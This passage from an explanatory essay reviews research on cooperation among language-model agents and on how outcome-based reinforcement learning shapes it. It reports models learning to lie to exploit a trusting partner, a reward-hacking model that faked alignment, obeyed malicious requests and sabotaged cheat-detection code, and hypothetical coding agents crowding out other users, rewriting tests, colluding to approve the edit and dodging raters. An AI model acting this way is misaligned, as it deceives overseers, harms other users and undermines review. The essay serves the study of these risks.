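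Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* that the mutation rate, how quickly new players replace old ones, and how much players remember can also determine whether a population ends up cooperating or defecting.

Whether cooperation lasts also depends on who meets whom. In *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, players live on a grid and copy whichever neighbor scores highest. When nobody made mistakes, players who always defected spread briefly before tit-for-tat took over, and most simulations stopped changing within a few dozen steps. Neighbors who reciprocate mostly meet each other, so they keep the benefits of cooperation among themselves. But copying the best neighbor every time involves little randomness, so these runs can't show how well tit-for-tat would withstand drift.

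### Passing strategies between language models

Researchers have begun running similar experiments with language models. In Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, twelve copies of a model each start with 10 units of a resource. In each round, half the agents decide how much to give a partner, who receives twice that amount. No pair meets twice, so an agent can't repay a favor directly. But it can see how generous its partner was in the previous round and a little about the partner's earlier partners.

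After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and write their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose in three of the five runs. In those runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent of its resources, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. This suggests there may be a threshold of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to locate it. With GPT-4o, final resources fell in all five runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then fell sharply.

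The strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent planned to start by giving 40 percent. A tenth-generation agent planned to start with 62 percent, consider how three earlier donors had behaved, and give less to anyone who had been stingy. A first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to start with 20 percent, and a tenth-generation one with 6 percent.

In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to remove twice as much from a partner. Claude agents did better with this option, although they hardly ever used it. Gemini agents used it in 14 percent of encounters and became much poorer.

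It isn't clear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. In its most successful run, more generous agents were only slightly more likely to survive, and new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. If new agents always gave 5 percentage points more than their advisers, giving would rise every generation even if the researchers picked the survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they couldn't rule out such a bias.

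### Separating selection from other changes

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) studied arithmetic instead of cooperation, but it used random survival as a control. The experiment ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt replaced it.

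One market fined agents for wrong answers, while another charged them for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. In the neutral condition, there was no money, and the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents each round:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fined for wrong answers** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
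| **Charged for tokens** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition. The rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it may mean that a model asked to reword a prompt tends to add instructions to work carefully. The market may therefore not have caused all of the 57-point rise among agents that were fined. Random replacement also reduced the 20 original lines of descent to an average of 6.7, so a strategy can become much more common without being any better.

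In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell because agents that wrote less also calculated worse, even though the market gave agents no reason to answer incorrectly. The agents never learned how the market worked, so they couldn't have planned this. Cooperation might also change as a side effect if it depends on something the market does reward. For example, some models cooperate less when they reason before choosing, so charging for tokens might make them more cooperative.

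Cooperation can also change without any selection. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had six copies of a model play repeated prisoner's dilemmas as individuals, against a rival team only, or against both teammates and rivals. Phi4 cooperated 43 percent of the time when it played both teammates and rivals, compared with 21 percent as an individual and 13 percent against rivals only. Qwen3 also cooperated most when it played both, but a third model, Cogito, did not. Instructions about whether to maximize personal or group scores differed across the three arrangements, which may explain some of the difference.

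### Hundreds of agents in three games

Widely used language models will belong to much larger populations. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or concerned for the group. The researchers had each model write strategies for both attitudes and turn them into computer code. The code could react to how many players had cooperated in the previous round, but not to which ones.

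The users' agents played in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, users compared their results with a random peer's and were more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. The table shows averages at the end of 100 simulations of 2,000 generations each. Welfare is 0 percent for the worst possible total score and 100 percent for the best.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
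|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pool | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Contributing to prevent a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish attitudes dominated all three games in groups of 64. Groups of 4 preserved much more cooperation in two of the games, which Willis and colleagues attribute mainly to selection between groups. Groups made up entirely of group-minded users earn a lot, and others copy their members. If half of all users are group-minded, a random group of 4 has a 1 in 16 chance of being made up entirely of them, while a random group of 64 has practically no chance.

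In large groups, cooperators also lost more of each point they contributed. In the shared-pool game, the pool doubles every contribution and divides it equally among the group, so someone who contributes 1 point gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of selection between groups.

In the disaster game, only half of the players had to contribute, and the group-minded strategies often contributed more than necessary. A user could switch to a selfish strategy, save the contribution and still avoid the disaster. This made selfishness attractive even in small groups.

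These models could cooperate when asked. In the shared-resource game, groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's group-minded strategies did well at every size. Cooperation declined because the simulated users copied whichever strategies had scored higher. A developer could train a model to cooperate when asked and still see cooperation disappear after release, if users gain more by giving it selfish instructions. But real users have habits and loyalties that the simulation leaves out, and they can pass laws or build reputation systems.

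Punishment may help cooperation last, but agents who defect until they are punished can still take over. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, gave each of eight copies of Llama 3 one of four strategies for a dinner where everyone splits the bill. Some agents ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them. In the two simulations where the model decided how many points punishment took away, these agents took over. In the four where it took 1 point from the punisher and 3 or 6 from the offender, cooperative strategies replaced them.

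Once everyone cooperated, agents who punished only offenders earned the same as agents who also punished those who failed to punish. In one simulation, the population then went back and forth between the two strategies. This resembles the drift between tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. Ten rounds of dinner are too few to tell whether it would eventually allow offenders to return.

### What these populations inherit

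A strategy in Nowak's simulations is a list of 4 or 16 probabilities, so it has no motive that could be sincere or selfish. Language models might have values, but three experiments that evolved language model agents never changed the parameters that would hold those values. Vallinder and Hughes passed written advice from one generation to the next, Pilgrim and colleagues passed on prompts, and Willis and colleagues passed on a choice of model and attitude. A tenth-generation Claude agent that lost its advice would have to start again like a first-generation agent.

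These results are therefore better evidence about which instructions spread than about which values a network can learn. They neither confirm nor rule out that organic alignment would make agents care about one another. They also can't show that directly trained values would drift like tit-for-tat, since a network's parameters don't change between generations unless someone trains it further.

To test whether values last, researchers would have to let training change the agents' parameters and pass those changes on. They could then remove all cheats for many generations, put a few back, and see whether the agents could still resist them. Comparing these agents with a second population whose survivors were chosen at random would show how much of any change came from selection. Researchers should also include some partners who can neither reward nor punish the agents, because a population can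 resist cheats very well without caring about anyone.

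## Does outcome-based reinforcement learning bring back indirect selection?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning, like natural selection, strengthens cooperation only when cooperating improves the result. A coding agent that shares a machine with other users will therefore become considerate or inconsiderate depending on which helps it pass its tests more often.

### Many attempts at one task

In this kind of training, a model usually attempts the same task several times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote 16 answers to each question during training, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). A program scores each answer, and training compares the scores. In one version, an attempt that scores G has an advantage of

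A = G − (average score of the other attempts)

Suppose passing earns 1 point and 4 of 16 attempts pass. A passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a failing one has 0 − 4/15, or about −0.27. Gradient descent then makes every fragment of text in the passing attempts more likely and every fragment in the failing ones less likely.

A passing attempt might contain a clever piece of code, a polite note to another user and a command that shuts down that user's program. Training makes all three more likely. If the note has no effect on the result, it will appear just as often in failing attempts, where training makes it less likely, and over many tasks the increases and decreases will roughly cancel. The command will keep becoming more likely if shutting down other programs frees memory that helps the agent pass.

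Let p be the share of attempts in which the agent crowds out other users, and let p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a number that training can change. If crowding attempts pass with probability s₁ and considerate ones with probability s₂, an average training step changes z by

Δz = η × p(1 − p) × (s₁ − s₂)

Here η is the step size, as before. Natural selection follows a similar rule. If a share x of a population has some trait, and animals with and without it leave f₁ and f₂ offspring on average, the share changes in one generation by

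Δx = x(1 − x) × (f₁ − f₂) / (average number of offspring)

Both changes depend on the difference in results, and both are zero if there is no variation. Kindness enters each formula only through its effect on the score.

Suppose attempts that crowd others out pass 30 percent of the time and considerate ones pass 20 percent of the time. With η = 1, an agent that initially crowds others out half the time will do so 90 percent of the time after about 130 steps. If considerate attempts passed more often by the same margin, the agent would become considerate just as fast.

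Direct training beforehand can delay this. An agent that begins by crowding others out in only 1 attempt in 100 takes about 1,080 steps to do so in half of its attempts. The delay may be long enough if developers stop early, but the agent still moves toward crowding others out. Only an agent that never tries crowding would be safe from learning it this way.

### Reasoning that the reward does not inspect

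Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model only for its final result. A model trained this way may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers became longer during training as they became more accurate. A model's parameters stay fixed while it reasons, but everything it writes affects what it writes next, so it can form a plan, find a flaw in it and try another.

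This has led some readers of Pope's work to reconsider the comparison with evolution. One reader suggested that very long reasoning on hard problems largely meets the conditions Pope set in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* for repeating what happened with humans, including a powerful inner learner that nobody supervises.

A supporter of Pope's argument disagreed. Training can adjust a model based on what it wrote while reasoning, whereas evolution can't encode an animal's experiences in its offspring's genes. The model also keeps its parameters from one problem to the next, instead of starting over as a newborn does. And it begins reinforcement learning with some representation of human values, because it has already learned from human text.

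These differences are real, but the first is less reassuring than it sounds, because outcome-based training adjusts the model's reasoning without scoring it. If the model writes "nobody checks how much memory I use" and then passes the test, training reinforces that sentence as much as the correct code. Developers could score the reasoning too, but the model might then learn to omit the sentence and still take the memory. Pope's supporter also expected developers to move some reasoning from human language into internal numbers, which people couldn't read directly.

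A single chain of reasoning is also much shorter than a life. At Pope's rate of two brain updates a second, 10,000 steps would take about 83 minutes. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes worries about AIs whose goals might change as a person's do over decades, not about what happens while an AI answers one question. An agent that worked for months and kept learning from its own discoveries would be closer to the human case.

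Byrnes accepts that developers can supervise such an agent much more closely than evolution supervised humans. But he doubts that testing before release could make anyone very confident in it, because an agent that keeps finding new options will face choices that no test included. Even Pope says it is false that reinforcement learning agents simply do what their developers trained them to do, though he thinks this idea is closer to the truth than most people in the debate believe.

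### How language models learned to take all the coins

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested how outcome rewards affect cooperation. They had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters play games against copies of themselves, and rewarded each player only for its own points.

One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got 0. The researchers called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models couldn't just recall the usual advice.

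In another game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide 10 coins in each of ten rounds. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than 10 in total, they get coins in proportion to their claims. They then see each other's hands and claims.

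The players earn the most in total if they tell the truth and the one with the better hand takes all 10 coins. That player earns 100 points and the other earns nothing, so each averages 50 if they get the better hand equally often. Now suppose one player always claims all 10 coins. With the better hand, this changes nothing. With the worse hand, both players claim 10, so the greedy player gets 5 coins worth 1 point each instead of nothing. Greed therefore raises that player's average by 2.5 points per round and lowers the partner's by 25. If both players are greedy, each averages 27.5.

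Cooperating here gives the partner ten times what the cooperator gives up, a much better ratio than in the earlier examples, but training still eliminated cooperation. Every trained model ended up playing greedily in these two games and in a third, where players divided hats, books and balls without talking.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out earning more than greedy players do. The Qwen models also did better than greedy players for a while in the two division games before collapsing. Llama and Gemma did badly in those games from the start, so they had little cooperation to lose.

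The agents in Trust-and-Split kept telling each other the truth about their hands even after they had begun claiming every coin for themselves. Lying would probably have gained them nothing, since the partner was going to claim every coin whatever it heard.

Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B, which they had set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit this more trusting partner by lying. With scissors against rock, for example, it would say that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for the arithmetic. A single training run against GPT-5 Nano gave a similar result. Lies that won coins became more common, although the researchers never rewarded lying itself.

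### Training that takes the partner's learning into account

Standard reinforcement learning can teach both copies to be greedy, even though ten rounds should be enough for reciprocity to work, since a partner can retaliate in round two against a player who takes everything in round one. The training treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. If partners don't yet retaliate reliably, greed earns more at that moment, so both copies learn it. Soon neither has a cooperative partner who could make cooperation worthwhile.

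Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment to avoid this. Let A₁ be the agent's advantage from its present move, A₂ the partner's advantage, and H the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting more. Leaving out a further small discount, training reinforces the move in proportion to

A₁ + β × A₂ × H

where β sets the strength of the extra term. Take β = 1 and a move that loses the agent 1 point and gives the partner 3. If the agent has been doing well and H = 2, the total is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training strengthens the helpful move. If the agent has been doing badly and H = −2, the total is −7, and training weakens it. The agent learns to help partners while things are going well and to stop when they aren't, much as tit-for-tat does.

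With this term, agents averaged 2.96 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1 without it. Full cooperation earns 3. The next table shows what Qwen agents earned per round in Trust-and-Split, depending on how they and their partners had trained. "Total points" means the researchers rewarded each player for the sum of both players' points.

| Agent's training | Partner trained on own points | Partner trained on total points | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
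|---|---|---|---|
| **Own points** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Total points** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

A greedy agent scores slightly more than a cooperative one against the partner trained on total points, but less against the partner trained with Advantage Alignment (30.0 versus 37.1). Training new agents against fixed Advantage Alignment partners confirmed this. The new agents learned to cooperate, although they were rewarded only for their own points, as were the agents that became greedy in self-play. So outcome rewards don't always produce selfish agents, and much as in evolution, the result depends on how the others respond.

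Cooperation of this kind looks instrumental. The Advantage Alignment agents earned 44.9 points to the 37.1 of partners trained on total points, which looks like exploitation, but part of that gap comes from two of the eight training runs, which failed and produced greedy agents. If those two behaved like ordinary greedy agents, the other six averaged about 43 points and their partners about 44, so the six did not exploit their partners.

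In the game with hats, books and balls, the same correction leaves a gap of about 131 to 114 against partners who always cooperate. The agents in this game apparently did take something extra from partners who never retaliated, which an agent that cared about its partner would have had no reason to do.

The method is also fragile. All three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3, broke down, and its output became garbled. If β is too large, an agent can increase the extra term by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a company wouldn't normally have for a rival's agent, though the finished agent can play without them. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two division games.

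### Cheating that spreads to other behavior

The rules of these games allowed selfish play. An agent can also earn its reward by breaking the rules, which AI researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can tamper with a test instead of writing code that passes it. This is a problem for cooperation because the agent gains by deceiving the developers who rely on the test.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. They taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. One trick was to make a program quit early in a way the test counted as success.

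Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing those tests, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It pretended to share its developers' aims, went along with malicious requests, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating.

The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it showed much less of the other misconduct. As with Betley and colleagues' insecure code, the same act had different effects depending on what it implied about whoever performed it.

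The formula for Δz treats each habit separately, so it has no close parallel to this kind of spread. Pope writes that training a model to act a certain way in some circumstances mainly makes it act similarly in similar ones, and he thinks this keeps the risks manageable. That may be right, but a model trained on human text can treat cheating on a test as similar to many other kinds of betrayal. The spread may also be beneficial, if passing a test honestly strengthens honesty elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks worked, so their results don't show how often a model would discover cheating by itself in ordinary training.

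### Team scores and direct rewards

One remedy is to score the whole team, as Muir did with his hens. In Trust-and-Split, agents rewarded for total points averaged 49.9 out of a possible 50 when both players had the same training. With a greedy partner, they earned only 17.5, less than greedy agents earn from each other. They had never needed to defend themselves. Training them with some greedy partners might help, but a reward for total points would still favor giving coins to a greedy partner who had the better hand.

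A team score also doesn't measure effects on anyone outside the team. Suppose two coding agents share a reward for passing a test. One rewrites the test so that anything passes, and the other, whose job is to review changes, approves the edit. The agents have cooperated, but to do something that their developers and the review process were supposed to prevent. Better cooperation among agents can therefore make it easier for them to exceed their authority.

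Developers can instead add a direct penalty to the outcome reward. In the earlier example, crowding out other users raised the chance of passing from 20 to 30 percent, which is worth 0.1 points per attempt. If raters notice crowding in a fraction d of the attempts that involve it and subtract q points each time, training will discourage it only when d × q exceeds 0.1. With a penalty of half a point, they must notice more than one case in five. If the agent can predict which cases they will notice, it can learn to crowd others out only in the rest, as Byrnes fears.

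The timing of direct training may matter too. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model further training on human ratings, it behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved in some agent tasks. The ratings had covered conversations, so good behavior again stayed close to where training had rewarded it. Including agent tasks in the ratings worked better.

A penalty for drifting too far from the original model can also slow the loss of cooperative habits. Piche and colleagues used a very small penalty in both division games, and the models still became greedy. A larger one might have preserved more cooperation, but it would also have slowed everything else the models were learning.

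Competition between developers adds another layer of selection. In a discussion of the opening part of Pope's essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, one reader pointed out that companies copy whichever methods do best on benchmarks, and that those methods attract more funding. Suppose one company penalizes its coding agent for crowding out other users and a rival doesn't. On a benchmark that counts only passed tests, the rival's agent scores 30 percent and the penalized agent scores 20 percent, so other companies copy the rival. A benchmark that also subtracted points for harm to other users could reverse that ranking.
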